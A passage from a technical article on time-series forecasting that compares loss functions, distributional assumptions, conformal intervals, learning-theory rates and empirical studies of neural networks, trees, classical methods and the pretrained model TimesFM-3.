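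Squared error leads to the mean. The average of $(y-q)^2$ over all outcomes $y$ changes with the forecast $q$ at the rate $2(q - \text{mean})$, which is zero only when $q$ is the mean. Absolute error leads to the median, which is a special case of the result for pinball loss. At quantile level $\tau$, pinball loss is

$$L_\tau(y,q) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y \ge q \\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y < q \end{cases}$$

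Suppose a forecaster raises $q$ by a tiny amount $\delta$. If the outcome is below $q$, which happens with probability $F(q)$, the loss rises by $(1-\tau)\delta$. Otherwise it falls by $\tau\delta$. The average change is

$$\delta\,\big[(1-\tau)F(q) - \tau(1-F(q))\big] = \delta\,\big[F(q)-\tau\big]$$

Raising the forecast $q$ lowers the expected pinball loss while $F(q)$ is below $\tau$ and increases it once $F(q)$ is above $\tau$. The loss is therefore lowest where $F(q) = \tau$, which is the $\tau$ quantile. With $\tau = 0.5$, pinball loss is half the absolute error, so minimizing absolute error gives the median. The derivation doesn't assume a particular distribution.

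The choice matters most for intermittent demand. Suppose a café orders bread from the bakery on three days in ten, and each order is one loaf plus a random number from a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts, with an average of 4. The average order is then five loaves, and average daily demand is 1.5 loaves.

| Forecast for every day | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error | Pinball loss at 0.9 |
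|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the median) | 1.50 | 8.70 | 1.35 |
| 1.5 (the mean) | 2.11 | 6.45 | 1.05 |
| 6 (the 0.9 quantile) | 4.75 | 26.70 | 0.57 |

As with the speciality cake, a forecast of zero has the lowest absolute error, the mean has the lowest squared error, and the 0.9 quantile has the lowest pinball loss. The mean's absolute error of 2.11 consists of 1.05 from the days without orders and about 1.06 from the rest. A network, a boosted tree or a linear model will forecast zero for this café if it is trained on absolute error. Comparing a model trained on squared error with one trained on absolute error is therefore partly a comparison of the two losses, and the choice of scoring measure can determine which model ranks higher.

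A linear regression fitted by least squares and a neural network trained on squared error both estimate the mean, whatever the distribution of outcomes. They minimize the same quantity, so the network depends on Gaussian errors no more and no less than the regression does. People describe least squares as a Gaussian method because it gives the same answer as fitting a Gaussian with constant variance by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable. This link explains much of the confusion about what the methods assume.

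Januschowski and colleagues report that M5 contestants did well with boosted trees trained on the Tweedie loss in LightGBM. The loss comes from a family of distributions with a spike at zero and a spread of positive values, which resembles the café's orders. For a forecast $\mu$, it changes at the rate $\mu^{-p}(\mu - y)$, with $p$ between 1 and 2. This rate averages zero when $\mu$ equals the mean, so the target is the same as for squared error, even if the outcomes do not follow a Tweedie distribution. However, the two losses weight errors differently. With $p = 1.5$, missing by one loaf has an eighth as much influence when the forecast is 4 as when it is 1, so a few busy products no longer dominate the training. Deep learning libraries did not offer this loss at the time, and one team that added it to DeepAR finished in the top three.

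### Networks with a chosen distribution

Some neural networks, such as the recurrent network DeepAR, require the user to choose a distribution for the outcomes. If it is Gaussian, the network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each future day, and training adjusts the weights to make the actual sales as probable as possible under those distributions. DeepAR forecasts several days ahead much as the bootstrap does, but draws each day's value from the predicted distribution instead of adding a past error. The network learns how the mean and spread depend on the past, but the shape of the distribution stays fixed.

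Switching DeepAR's distribution from a Student-t to a negative binomial cut its average loss on the M5 data by about a fifth. The Student-t is symmetric, has heavier tails than the Gaussian, and gives some probability to negative sales, whereas the negative binomial covers only whole numbers from zero upwards. The improvement was concentrated in the upper tail. The loss fell by 76% at the 0.995 quantile, from 0.310 to 0.074, but by only 8% at the median, from 0.766 to 0.705. The bad assumption would therefore have mattered little to a retailer forecasting typical sales, but much more to one setting safety stocks from the upper quantiles.

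Januschowski and colleagues also tested MQCNN, a network that outputs quantiles directly without assuming a distribution. Its average loss was 0.351, almost the same as DeepAR's with the negative binomial. The winner of the M5 uncertainty contest, which used boosted trees, had 0.336. These results are from 2021 and mostly used default settings, but they show the pattern that theory predicts, in which a well-chosen distribution adds little loss and a badly chosen one adds far more than the difference between good models of different families.

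Even a sensible choice of distribution can misrepresent the data. A negative binomial with the café's mean and variance gives a 52% chance of a day without orders, when the true chance is 70%. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance is less accurate at the 0.9 quantile, which matters to the baker. It puts that quantile at 4.75 loaves, but the café orders more than that on 17% of days instead of 10%.

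### Networks without one

The simplest way to avoid assuming a fixed shape for the distribution is to give the network one output for each quantile and train it on the sum of their pinball losses. This training doesn't guarantee that the outputs are in order, so the forecast for the 0.8 quantile may exceed the one for 0.9. Developers sort the outputs or add a penalty for those that are out of order. Hanus and Baruník (2023) use a penalty in a network that forecasts hourly electricity prices. Its outputs are probabilities instead of quantiles, and the forecast distribution can take any shape that fits the data.

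Another way is to treat the forecast as a choice among categories. The original Chronos rescaled each series, divided the range of values into several thousand bins, and predicted a probability for every bin, as a language model does for every word. Such a forecast can have a spike at zero and a hump at five, which suits the café. But the training loss ignores the order of the bins, so when the true bin is 100, it penalizes probability on bin 101 as heavily as probability on bin 900. The network must learn from examples that neighbouring bins are similar. It also cannot forecast values beyond its largest bin. The later Chronos-2 outputs quantiles instead.

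The tails of a distribution are harder to estimate without assuming its shape. Daily sales exceed their 0.995 quantile about once in 200 days, so a model that assumes no shape has about four such days in two years of records to learn from. A Gaussian model estimates the quantile from the mean and variance of all 730 days, and the estimate is accurate if the Gaussian shape is right.

A test of pretrained models suggests that assuming no fixed distribution does little to ensure well-calibrated intervals. *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas, 2026) examines 80% intervals from six such models and measures how far the share of outcomes outside them was from 20%. Sundial, which assumes no fixed distribution and generates sample futures by gradually transforming random noise, had a gap of about 45 percentage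 points on the hourly load of Poland's power grid, so roughly 65% of outcomes fell outside its intervals. TiRex, a recurrent network, had a gap of 1 to 4 points on the same data.

On second-by-second traffic counts from a Romanian junction, the interval coverage of Toto, which assumes a mixture of Student-t distributions, was off by 7 percentage points at a horizon of 30 minutes. TimesFM was almost perfectly calibrated 10 seconds ahead, but at 30 minutes its coverage was off by 73 points, and its intervals missed about nine outcomes in ten. This comparison is weak evidence because the traffic record lasts about two hours and only two test windows fit at the longest horizon. The Polish data are better evidence because they allow several hundred windows. The models without a fixed distribution did not do better as a group on either dataset.

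### Trees can be just as free

A tree stores past outcomes in its leaves, and the outcomes in each leaf give a rough estimate of the distribution. Suppose one leaf contains ten past Saturdays, with sales of 104, 110, 113, 118, 121, 124, 126, 130, 137 and 152 loaves. A tree trained on squared error forecasts their average, 123.5. With pinball loss at 0.9, the leaf's forecast is the 0.9 quantile, 137. LightGBM has this loss built in. The forecaster fits a separate model for each quantile, and the predicted quantiles can cross, as a network's can.

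*Forecasting Long-term Food Demand in Humanitarian Logistics* (Lindell, 2025) uses this approach to forecast demand for food commodities twelve months ahead for the UN World Food Programme. The quantile forecasts from LightGBM had lower errors than those from models that assumed a Gaussian distribution, but the upper quantiles were unstable. A tree has the least data in the upper quantiles, where an aid agency most needs a reliable forecast.

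Quantile regression forests need no special loss function. They are ordinary random forests that keep all the past outcomes in each leaf. To forecast a new day, the forest finds the day's leaf in each tree, pools the outcomes in those leaves and reads off any quantile. According to Januschowski and colleagues, Amazon used such forests for products with little or no sales history before deep learning replaced them. New products often lack some of the inputs, so a product may stop partway down a tree, at a node holding thousands of past examples. Pooling all of these would let the trees where the product stopped earliest dominate the forecast, so Amazon's engineers drew the same number of examples from each tree.

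The level set forecaster, also from Amazon, turns any model's point forecasts into distributions. It groups past cases that received nearly the same forecast and takes quantiles of the outcomes in each group. If the model forecast about 100 loaves on 60 past days, the sales on those days become the distribution for the next forecast of 100. Applied to the point forecasts that won the M5 accuracy contest, the method had an average loss of 0.356 on individual products, within the range of the top five in the separate uncertainty contest (0.336 to 0.361). It assumes that equal forecasts carry equal uncertainty, so a forecast of 100 for a quiet Tuesday and one for the day of a street festival would get the same interval.

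Boosted trees can also estimate the parameters of a chosen distribution, much as DeepAR does with a neural network. Every family can therefore forecast with or without a chosen distribution. On a growing series, though, quantiles taken from a tree's leaves lag behind the data, just as its point forecasts do.

### Conformal intervals

Conformal intervals use a model's past forecast errors and work for ARIMA, trees and networks. The bakery fits its model only on its earlier records, forecasts 99 later days, and sorts the 99 errors by size. If the 90th smallest is 22 loaves, the 90% interval for a forecast of 140 runs from 118 to 162.

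If tomorrow's error and the 99 old ones are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 100 is equally likely, then tomorrow's error has the same chance of being in any position from smallest to largest. The chance that it is among the smallest 90 is therefore at least 90%. This guarantee holds for any distribution of errors and any model, although a bad model's intervals will be wide.

However, the 90% coverage is an average over all days. If Saturdays are harder to forecast than Tuesdays, intervals of a single width will cover too few Saturdays and too many Tuesdays, unless the forecaster scales the errors or calibrates each weekday separately. Errors also grow with the horizon, so a 30-day forecast needs 30 sets of errors, one for each day ahead.

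Drift is the more serious weakness because it makes the errors no longer exchangeable. Suppose the errors in the calibration period were roughly Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10 loaves, so that the 90% interval was about ±16.4. If a competitor then opens nearby and the standard deviation doubles to 20, the same interval contains only 59% of outcomes. Using only the most recent errors helps, as do adaptive versions that widen the interval after each miss and narrow it after each success, but both react only after the misses have begun. A shorter calibration window also makes the width noisier, since a 90% interval from 19 errors depends on the second largest of them.

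### The assumption that remains

Bootstrap, leaf-based and conformal intervals replace the normal distribution with past data, so they all assume that those data are still relevant. Networks with quantile outputs make the same assumption, because their weights are fitted to past data. Shachmurove acknowledged this in the survey that made the strongest claim for networks, writing that they are "at the mercy of the sample data" and describing forecasting with them as an imitation of the past.

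A model can forecast well only if the rule that links the available inputs to the distribution of outcomes persists. Sales can grow and seasons can shift, as long as those changes follow a rule that the model has learned or that a forecaster has written into its formula. Pretrained models relax this requirement in one respect, because they can take the rule from other series. If hundreds of shops in the training data lost a third of their sales when a rival opened, a pretrained model may recognize the same drop in a new series after a few days. It can't account for the rival beforehand unless an input indicates the opening.

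The mathematics of neural networks also relies on assumptions about distributions. *Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting* gives conditions under which an autoregressive network is stable, assuming that the errors are independent and drawn from the same distribution. That distribution need not be Gaussian, but it cannot change from year to year.

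## What statistical theory says about flexible models and sample size

A flexible model can capture patterns that a simple formula may miss, but it needs more data to estimate. Statistical theory can quantify this trade-off by splitting the expected squared error of a forecast into three parts. The first is the variance of the noise, which no model can reduce. The second is misspecification, the squared gap between the true relation and the closest one the model can express. The third is estimation error, which comes from fitting the parameters on limited data.

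### What each parameter costs

Suppose a shop's monthly sales vary around a fixed average with noise variance $\sigma^2$. The average of $n$ past months misses the true average by a squared error of $\sigma^2/n$ on average, so this one parameter costs $1/n$ of the noise variance. In a least-squares regression with $p$ parameters the costs add up:

$$\text{expected squared error} \approx \sigma^2 + \text{misspecification} + \frac{p}{n}\,\sigma^2$$

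Four years of monthly sales give 48 values. A formula with a level, a trend and an extra effect for December has 3 parameters, and estimating them adds about 6% of the noise variance to the expected squared forecast error. A formula with a trend and a separate level for every calendar month has 13 parameters, which add about 27%. The larger formula therefore forecasts better only if the smaller one's misspecification adds more than about 21% of the noise variance to its error. If the noise has a standard deviation of 100 loaves, the smaller formula's seasonal pattern must be wrong by more than about 46 loaves in a typical month for the larger one to forecast better.

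Weaker patterns require longer records. If the smaller formula's misspecification adds error equal to 5% of the noise variance, the ten extra parameters improve forecasts only after 200 months, or nearly 17 years. The $p/n$ rule also understates the error that comes from estimating large models on short records. For random, normally distributed inputs, this error is exactly $p/(n-p-1)$ of the noise variance, or 7% for the 3-parameter model and 38% for the 13-parameter model.

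Nearly the same rule holds for trees. If a leaf holds $N$ of the $n$ past cases, its average has an error variance of $\sigma^2/N$. About $N/n$ of future cases will fall into that leaf, so it adds $\sigma^2/n$ to the total error, as much as one regression parameter does. Tan, Agarwal and Yu (2021), in *A cautionary tale on fitting decision trees to data from additive models*, proved that each leaf adds between half and six times this amount, apart from a small term for empty leaves. Their result does not include the extra error from searching the same data for the best splits. For networks, Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, found that the number of non-zero weights replaces $p$, with extra factors for the network's depth and the logarithm of $n$.

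*Explainable Machine Learning for Macroeconomic and Financial Nowcasting* (Attolico, 2025) reviews methods for estimating current GDP before the official figures appear. Consistent with this arithmetic, it reports that even the most flexible models can lose much of their advantage over an autoregression or a random walk when samples are short and noise is high.

### Why global models can afford flexibility

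If a chain has 100 similar shops and fits one formula to all of them, the number of observations rises to 4,800. The error added by estimating the parameters then falls to 0.3% of the noise variance for 13 parameters and 0.06% for 3. The larger formula now forecasts better if it reduces the error from misspecification by more than about 0.2% of the noise variance.

This calculation assumes that the same 13 numbers suit every shop. If seaside shops peak in August and city shops in December, a pooled calendar formula is wrong for both. Local and global methods can nevertheless produce the same forecasts, as Montero-Manso and Hyndman proved in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series*. Each local model makes a forecast from the history of its own series. If all the histories differ, a single function can map each one to the matching forecast. If two histories are identical,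 a single function still works, because any local fitting procedure gives both the same model and so the same forecast. The proof does not assume that the series resemble one another.

In the example, a global model that takes at least 12 months of history as input can identify a seaside shop from last August's sales. One that takes only the last three months can't distinguish the two kinds of shop in May. Global models therefore need longer memory than local ones to produce the same forecasts.

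The theorem shows that a suitable global function exists, though a forecaster may need a great deal of data to find it. Montero-Manso and Hyndman approach this problem with a bound on how far the error on new data can exceed the error on the training data. For $K$ independent series with $N$ effective observations each, and errors scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it holds with probability $1-\delta$ that

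$$E_{\text{new}} < E_{\text{train}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal{H}| + \log(2/\delta)}{2NK}}$$

Here $|\mathcal{H}|$ is the number of forecasting functions the software could have chosen. With local models this number is a product over all the series, so its logarithm grows with each added series. With a global model the number stays the same however many series are added.

A computer stores a parameter as one of about $2^{64}$ numbers, so each parameter adds about 44 to the logarithm. For 100 shops with 48 months each and $\delta = 0.05$, local models with 3 parameters per shop have 300 parameters, and the square root is 1.18. For one global model with 13 parameters, the square root is 0.25, and the model would need 300 parameters for its bound to be as loose as the local one. The local figure is useless as a guarantee because the error cannot exceed 1 anyway. Montero-Manso and Hyndman use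 the bounds only to compare approaches, and treat it as a rule of thumb that a better bound means a better method.

A forecaster can use the additional complexity for longer memory, nonlinear terms, trees or a network. Splitting the 100 shops into ten groups and fitting one model to each is a compromise between local and global modeling. But if the shops all respond to the same weather and holidays, their series are not independent and contain less information than the bound assumes. For any single series, the bound is more favorable for a local model than for a global model of the same form, because the local model fits that series at least as well as one that must also fit the other 99.

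### What it costs to know nothing about the form

So far each model has had a fixed number of parameters. Suppose instead that the forecaster assumes only that the relation between $d$ inputs and the next value is smooth. One way to estimate it is to cut the range of every input into intervals of width $h$, which gives about $h^{-d}$ cells, and to fit a small formula in each. By the $p/n$ rule, the estimation cost is proportional to $h^{-d}/n$. If the relation has smoothness $s$, the small formulas miss it by about $h^s$, or $h^{2s}$ when squared. Narrow cells reduce the second error and raise the first. The two balance when $h^{2s+d} = 1/n$, which gives a squared error above the noise of order

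$$n^{-2s/(2s+d)}$$

The statistician Charles Stone showed in 1982 that no method can guarantee a faster rate for every function of this smoothness. Smoothness $s = 2$ means, roughly, that the slope changes gradually, without kinks. With 12 lags as inputs, the exponent is then $-4/16$, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data, compared with twice as much for a parametric model of the correct form. The data needed to halve the error grows quickly with the number of inputs, from 2.4 times as much with one input to 3.4 times with three and 128 times with 24. Statisticians call this growth the curse of dimensionality.

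Neural networks cannot beat Stone's rate on smoothness alone. Imaizumi and Fukumizu (2020), in *Advantage of Deep Neural Networks for Estimating Functions with Singularity on Hypersurfaces*, point out that kernel methods, Fourier series and Gaussian processes all reach this rate, so a theorem about smooth functions in general can't explain why networks would do better. The explanation has to come from some structure in the relation beyond smoothness.

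### Structure that separates networks from trees

*Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* (Barron, 1993) proves that the best network with one hidden layer of $m$ units approximates a function with a squared error of at most a constant times $C^2/m$, where $C$ measures how strongly the function oscillates. The exponent of $m$ does not depend on the number of inputs, $d$. Classical expansions fit only the multipliers on a fixed list of terms, such as powers or sine waves. For the same class of functions, no fixed list of $m$ terms can guarantee a squared error below the order of $m^{-2/d}$. With 12 inputs, halving the error takes 64 times as many terms but only twice as many hidden units. A fixed list must cover the vast number of directions along which a function might vary, whereas training can turn a network's units towards the directions that matter.

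Fitting the $m$ units from $n$ observations adds an error of about $(md/n)\log n$. With the best $m$, the total error falls roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes about four times the data, whatever the number of inputs. However, $C$ can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, and Barron knew of no algorithm that provably finds good weights in a reasonable time. His comparison also doesn't cover trees, because their splits depend on the data and so they have no fixed list of terms.

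Schmidt-Hieber's theorem concerns functions composed of simpler ones. Suppose each of 12 lags affects sales through its own smooth curve, the effects add up, and the sum passes through one more smooth curve that levels off near the shop's baking capacity. The whole function has 12 inputs, but each curve has only one, and addition is perfectly smooth. A deep ReLU network can then estimate the function almost as fast as if it had one input, with squared error shrinking at a rate of $n^{-4/5}$ for $s = 2$, apart from logarithmic factors. Halving the squared error takes about 2.4 times the data, compared with 16 times without this structure. In general, the component that is slowest to estimate sets the rate, which depends on that component's number of variables rather than the whole function's.

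*Robust nonparametric regression based on deep ReLU neural networks* (2023) notes, citing earlier work, that a forecaster who knew the effects add up could reach the same rate with a regression built for additive effects. The network's advantage is that the forecaster need not specify the structure. Schmidt-Hieber proved that wavelet estimators, which build a function from small localized waves, cannot exploit that structure. His theorem on networks assumes that the observations are independent with normal noise, most of the network's weights are zero, the number of non-zero weights suits the sample size, and training comes close to the lowest possible training error.

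Single trees do badly on the same kind of function. Tan, Agarwal and Yu considered sums of $k$ curves with continuous slopes, each depending on one input. They proved that no single tree of the usual kind can have an expected squared error below the order of $n^{-2/(k+2)}$, whereas the best methods for such sums reach about $n^{-2/3}$. With 12 curves, halving the error takes 128 times the data for a tree and 2.8 times for the best methods. The bound holds even if the splits are chosen with full knowledge of the true function, so a better search for splits could not beat it.

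A decision tree's forecast for a case uses only the training cases in the same leaf. Suppose price and temperature both affect ice-cream sales and their effects add up. A linear regression estimates the effect of temperature from all days. A tree that has split on price must estimate it separately within each price group, from a fraction of the data.

The proof covers "honest" trees, which use one sample to choose the splits and another to compute the leaf averages. It does not cover forests or boosting. In the accompanying simulations, forests did better than single trees, though still worse than the best possible rate. Boosted trees can avoid the problem altogether on additive functions, because a tree with one split depends on only one input, and a sum of such trees is a sum of one-input functions. The theorem is therefore a strong argument against single trees but only a weak one against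 the LightGBM models that forecasters use.

Imaizumi and Fukumizu studied another kind of structure, functions that are smooth within regions but jump at the boundaries between them, which may be curved. They compared networks with linear estimators, such as kernel methods, splines and Gaussian processes, whose forecasts are weighted sums of past outcomes with weights that depend only on the inputs. With five inputs and smoothness 2 both within the regions and along the boundaries, the network's squared error falls as $n^{-1/3}$, while that of a linear estimator falls no faster than $n^{-1/4}$. Halving the error therefore takes 8 times the data for the network and at least 16 times for a linear estimator. The network's advantage disappears if the boundaries are smooth enough relative to the function.

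Two ReLU units can approximate a step, and further layers can make the step follow a curve, so a network needs few weights to represent such a boundary. The theorem does not cover whether training would find those weights. In an earlier version, *Deep Neural Networks Learn Non-Smooth Functions Effectively* (2018), Imaizumi and Fukumizu claim an advantage over linear estimators but not over every other method. Trees are not linear estimators, since they use the outcomes to place their splits. A tree needs only one split for a jump at a fixed price, but it needs a staircase of many splits for a boundary that runs diagonally or along a curve in several inputs. No result here ranks networks above boosted trees for the jumps common in sales data.

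### When observations depend on one another

Most of these theorems assume independent observations, but the observations in a time series are dependent. Theorists extend the theorems to time series by assuming that this dependence fades over time. They usually measure it with the $\beta$-mixing coefficient, which describes how much knowing the series up to today changes the probabilities of events $j$ or more days ahead. In the established shop with $\phi = 0.8$, the dependence fades exponentially, and only 0.1% of an unusual day's effect on expected sales remains after 30 days. Exponential fading barely affects the rates.

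Kurisu, Fukami and Koike (2022), in *Adaptive deep learning for nonlinear time series models*, studied autoregressions of unknown nonlinear form. They proved that networks trained with a penalty on non-zero weights nearly reach the best possible convergence rates for several types, including additive and threshold autoregressions. In a threshold autoregression, the coefficients switch when a past value crosses some level. The network's error then falls with sample size $n$ almost as fast as the $1/n$ rate of a parametric model, even though the network is given no information about whether a threshold exists or where it lies.

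These proofs required sparse networks with bounded weights, and inputs within a fixed range. The fixed range is a problem for autoregressions, because their inputs are past outcomes, which may have no upper limit. Brown removed all of these restrictions and showed that ordinary fully connected networks reach Stone's rate, up to logarithmic factors, when dependence fades exponentially. His results also cover quantile regression, so they apply to forecasts trained on pinball loss. Random forests have a weaker guarantee. Attolico's review cites a 2020 proof by Goehry that their error shrinks to zero as the sample grows, for dependent series that are stationary (their statistical behaviour does not change over time).

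Dependence between days can shrink the effective sample even when the rate is unchanged. For estimating average daily sales in the shop with $\phi = 0.8$, two years of records are only as informative as 81 independent days, because the variance of the average is $(1+\phi)/(1-\phi) = 9$ times larger. Dependence affects estimates of an autoregression's coefficients much less, and the $p/n$ rule still holds approximately if the one-step errors are independent. General guarantees, however, must cover the worst case. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the standard technique, which divides the series into nearly independent blocks and counts the blocks instead of the days. If the dependence lasts a month, two years of daily sales contain about 24 blocks.

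Such counts may be too pessimistic. Kengne and Wade (2024), in *Robust deep learning from weakly dependent data*, derived a guarantee in which $n$ observations count as roughly $n^{\gamma/(\gamma+1)}$, where $\gamma$ is larger the faster the dependence fades. With $\gamma = 1$, 10,000 days would count as about 100, apart from a constant. *A general framework for deep learning* (2025) later obtained the same rates as for independent data, up to logarithmic factors, for several kinds of dependence that fade quickly, so part of the earlier loss probably came from the method of proof.

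Theory provides much less guidance for series whose dependence doesn't fade. In a random walk, today's shock affects every later value, and Kurisu and colleagues believe that their conditions exclude such series, though they know of no formal proof. Forecasters can often difference the series first, but then the guarantee applies to the differences. The theorems also concern error on a fresh copy of the series, whereas a real forecast starts from the end of the training data. Kurisu and colleagues bound the discrepancy by a term that shrinks as the forecast date moves further ahead, so the guarantee is weakest for the nearest dates.

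### What the rates leave out

A rate describes how fast the error shrinks as the sample grows, but the size of the error also depends on a constant that the theorems rarely supply. The table shows squared error above the noise, as a share of the noise variance. It assumes that the constant, in the same units, is 1 for an unknown smooth function of 12 inputs and 1 for each curve in a sum of 12 smooth curves. The last column corresponds to a chain with 20,000 series of 730 days each.

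| Model | 48 observations | 4,800 | 14.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 parameters, missing a pattern worth 5% | 11% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| 13 parameters, correct form | 27% | 0.3% | under 0.001% |
| Unknown smooth function of 12 inputs | 38% | 12% | 1.6% |
| Unknown sum of 12 smooth curves | 54% | 1.4% | 0.002% |

The wrong formula with 3 parameters is best on 48 observations and worst on 14.6 million. In between, the ranking depends on the invented constants. With a constant of 0.1, the model in the third row would have an error of 4% on 48 observations and beat both formulas. Schmidt-Hieber suspects that networks have large constants, which would explain why they usually outperform other methods only on large samples. Theory can therefore predict that a flexible model will overtake a misspecified one, but finding the sample size at which this happens takes experiments on data with a known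 structure.

The other large omission is training. A theorem about the best network of a given size applies to a real network only if training gets close to that best one. Schmidt-Hieber proved that when a network's training error is well above the lowest possible, its forecast error is proportional to the gap, however suitable the network's design. Linear regression doesn't have this problem, since least squares has an exact solution. Newer work studies the training procedure itself. *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data* (2026) analyses networks with more weights than needed, trained by gradient descent on series whose dependence fades exponentially or somewhat more slowly, with AR(1) as a simple example.

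The rates also assume that the relation stays the same while the data accumulate. Kurisu and colleagues allow gradual change by making time an extra input, scaled to run from 0 at the start of the record to 1 at the end. This works for estimating how the relation changed in the past, but a forecast needs the relation at a time just after 1, outside the training data, so it depends on how the model extrapolates.

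Change over time limits how much a long record can help. Suppose a shop's average sales move by a random step with a standard deviation of 1 loaf each day, and daily noise has a standard deviation of 10. Averaging the last $w$ days leaves a squared error of $100/w$ from the noise and adds about $w/3$ because the true average has moved during those days. The best window is about 17 days, which gives a total error of 12% of the noise variance. Ten more years of records would not reduce that figure. If the averages of 100 shops move by the same steps and their noise is independent, pooling them with a two-day window cuts the error to less than 2% of one shop's noise variance.

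## Experiments on data with a known or controlled structure

Researchers can generate series from a formula they choose, such as an AR(1) model with known coefficients, and test how well each model forecasts them. Because they know the formula, they can work out the best possible forecast and measure how far each model falls short of it. They can also change one feature at a time, such as the length of the history.

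Generated data also prevent leakage, because no pretrained model can have trained on series that did not exist yet. Public data rarely offer that assurance. *Foundation or Formula* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) cites a count of 401 data sets used to test 22 pretrained models, and only about 6% of the data sets had never appeared in any model's training corpus. A model may still be familiar with the type of series generated, because developers train partly on synthetic data that may include thousands of AR(1) series.

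### Networks, trees and the best possible forecast

Fischer, Krauss and Treichel (2018), in *Machine learning for time series forecasting*, ran networks, trees and other learners on eight processes, ranging from a linear autoregression to a "sign process", in which the expected next value depends only on whether the sum of the last two values is positive or negative. From each process they generated 1,000 series of 2,500 values, trained every model on the first 2,000 values and tested it on the last 500. The models received the last two values and forecast only whether the next move would be up or down. The linear model was logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability.

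The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts.

| Model | Linear autoregression | Sign process | Average of all eight | Average with large jumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible forecast | 65.6 | 71.7 | 74.5 | – |
| Network, 100 hidden units | 65.5 | 69.1 | 73.4 | 63.9 |
| Boosted trees | 64.2 | 70.6 | 73.0 | 60.3 |
| Random forest | 63.3 | 69.6 | 72.3 | 60.3 |
| Logistic regression | 65.5 | 61.2 | 72.1 | 66.2 |
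| Single tree | 60.5 | 66.6 | 69.6 | 58.4 |

On average, the network came within about a point of the best possible forecast. Boosted trees did best on the sign process, where the boundary between "up" and "down" has straight edges and corners, like the regions a tree creates. Logistic regression matched the network on the linear process but was ten points below the best possible forecast on the sign process.

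For the last column, Fischer and colleagues added about ten permanent jumps in level to each series, with a standard deviation ten times that of the noise. The linear model then did best and the trees did badly. A tree's splits sit at fixed levels, so a jump sends later values to the wrong leaves. Better inputs recovered some of the loss. With smaller jumps, removing the estimated jumps and adding recent changes as inputs raised the accuracy of boosted trees from 65.3% to 69.5%. With the same treatment, the network reached 70.5% and logistic regression 70.0%.

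The number of lags mattered less, as long as there were enough. Compared with using two lags, average accuracy fell by two points with one lag and by only 0.4 points with five.

These results are from 2018, before pretrained models existed, and the conditions favored flexible models, with two thousand training values, the equivalent of more than five years of daily sales. The task also ignored the size of each move, so a model could score well while missing by a wide margin. Fischer and colleagues used standard settings throughout, so the half-point gap between the network and boosted trees might disappear with tuning.

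### How the ranking changes with length

Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2019), in *Machine Learning vs Statistical Methods for Time Series Forecasting*, tested whether short series explained an earlier finding, based on monthly series averaging 118 observations, that simple statistical methods beat learned ones. They took 90 real series from many fields and cut each to 1,000 observations, which controlled the length of the data but not the process that generated them. They fitted every model to the first 18 values, forecast the next one, added the observed value to the training data and repeated this to the end of the series.

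Five methods were statistical (including ARIMA, ETS and seasonal naive) and five were learned (including a random forest and a model tree). For forecasts one step ahead, the statistical methods ranked better up to about 144 observations, the longest history in the earlier study, and the learned methods ranked better on longer histories. For forecasts 18 steps ahead, the learned methods only caught up with the statistical ones, and ARIMA had the best average rank of any single method.

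Theory predicts this crossover, but the experiment doesn't show exactly where it would occur in other data. The study included no neural networks or boosted trees, and one of its "learned" methods was a penalized linear regression. All the models were local, and a global model could overtake the statistical methods when each series is much shorter.

In *SynTSBench* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025), most networks trained on a single generated data set also had lower errors when the series were longer. The training series had 1,000, 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 values.

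### TimesFM-3 and the classical methods

Ebrahim and colleagues tested a pretrained model, Google's TimesFM-3, against classical methods on series from nine processes. For each process, they generated 200 series at each of four lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 observations), 7,200 in all. Each method forecast the next 12 values.

ARIMA is the correct form for four of the processes and gives the correct average for a fifth, whose noise variance changes over time. ETS is correct for one. No classical form is correct for the other three: a series whose level jumps once, growth that flattens along an S-shaped curve, and intermittent demand.

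The classical methods were automatic ARIMA, automatic ETS, seasonal naive, Theta (roughly, simple exponential smoothing with a drift added) and the average of the ARIMA, ETS and Theta forecasts. They were given the true season length, as an analyst would do knowing that the data are monthly. TimesFM-3 received only the past values. Ebrahim and colleagues fixed the processes, error measures and five hypotheses on 8 September 2026, before producing any forecasts.

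TimesFM-3 had the lowest average MASE in 16 of the 36 combinations, automatic ARIMA in 10, and the other classical methods in the remaining 10. In paired tests against the classical methods, TimesFM-3 had 113 significant wins and 19 significant losses across 180 comparisons. Against automatic ARIMA alone, it had 11 wins and 9 losses.

The next table divides each method's average error by that of the best method for the same process and length.

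| Method | Median ratio | Worst ratio | Worst ratio without the two-season cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.01 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 1.03 | 2.22 | 1.62 |
| Average of ARIMA, ETS and Theta | 1.11 | 3.00 | 2.08 |
| Automatic ETS | 1.19 | 3.50 | 2.72 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.20 | 5.65 | 5.65 |
| Theta | 1.25 | 4.69 | 4.69 |

TimesFM-3 and automatic ARIMA performed nearly equally in a typical case but differed in their worst cases. Ebrahim and colleagues chose the worst ratio as a summary only after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than their planned tests.

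The largest ARIMA and ETS failures came on seasonal series with 24 observations, or two full seasons. On data from an ETS process, automatic ETS had a MASE of 3.03, against 1.14 for seasonal naive and 1.15 for TimesFM-3. The family was correct, but the software did not choose a seasonal version for any of the 200 series. The AICc score it minimizes explains why. For $n$ observations and $k$ parameters, it is, up to a constant,

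$$n\log(\text{sum of squared errors}) + 2k + \frac{2k(k+1)}{n-k-1}$$

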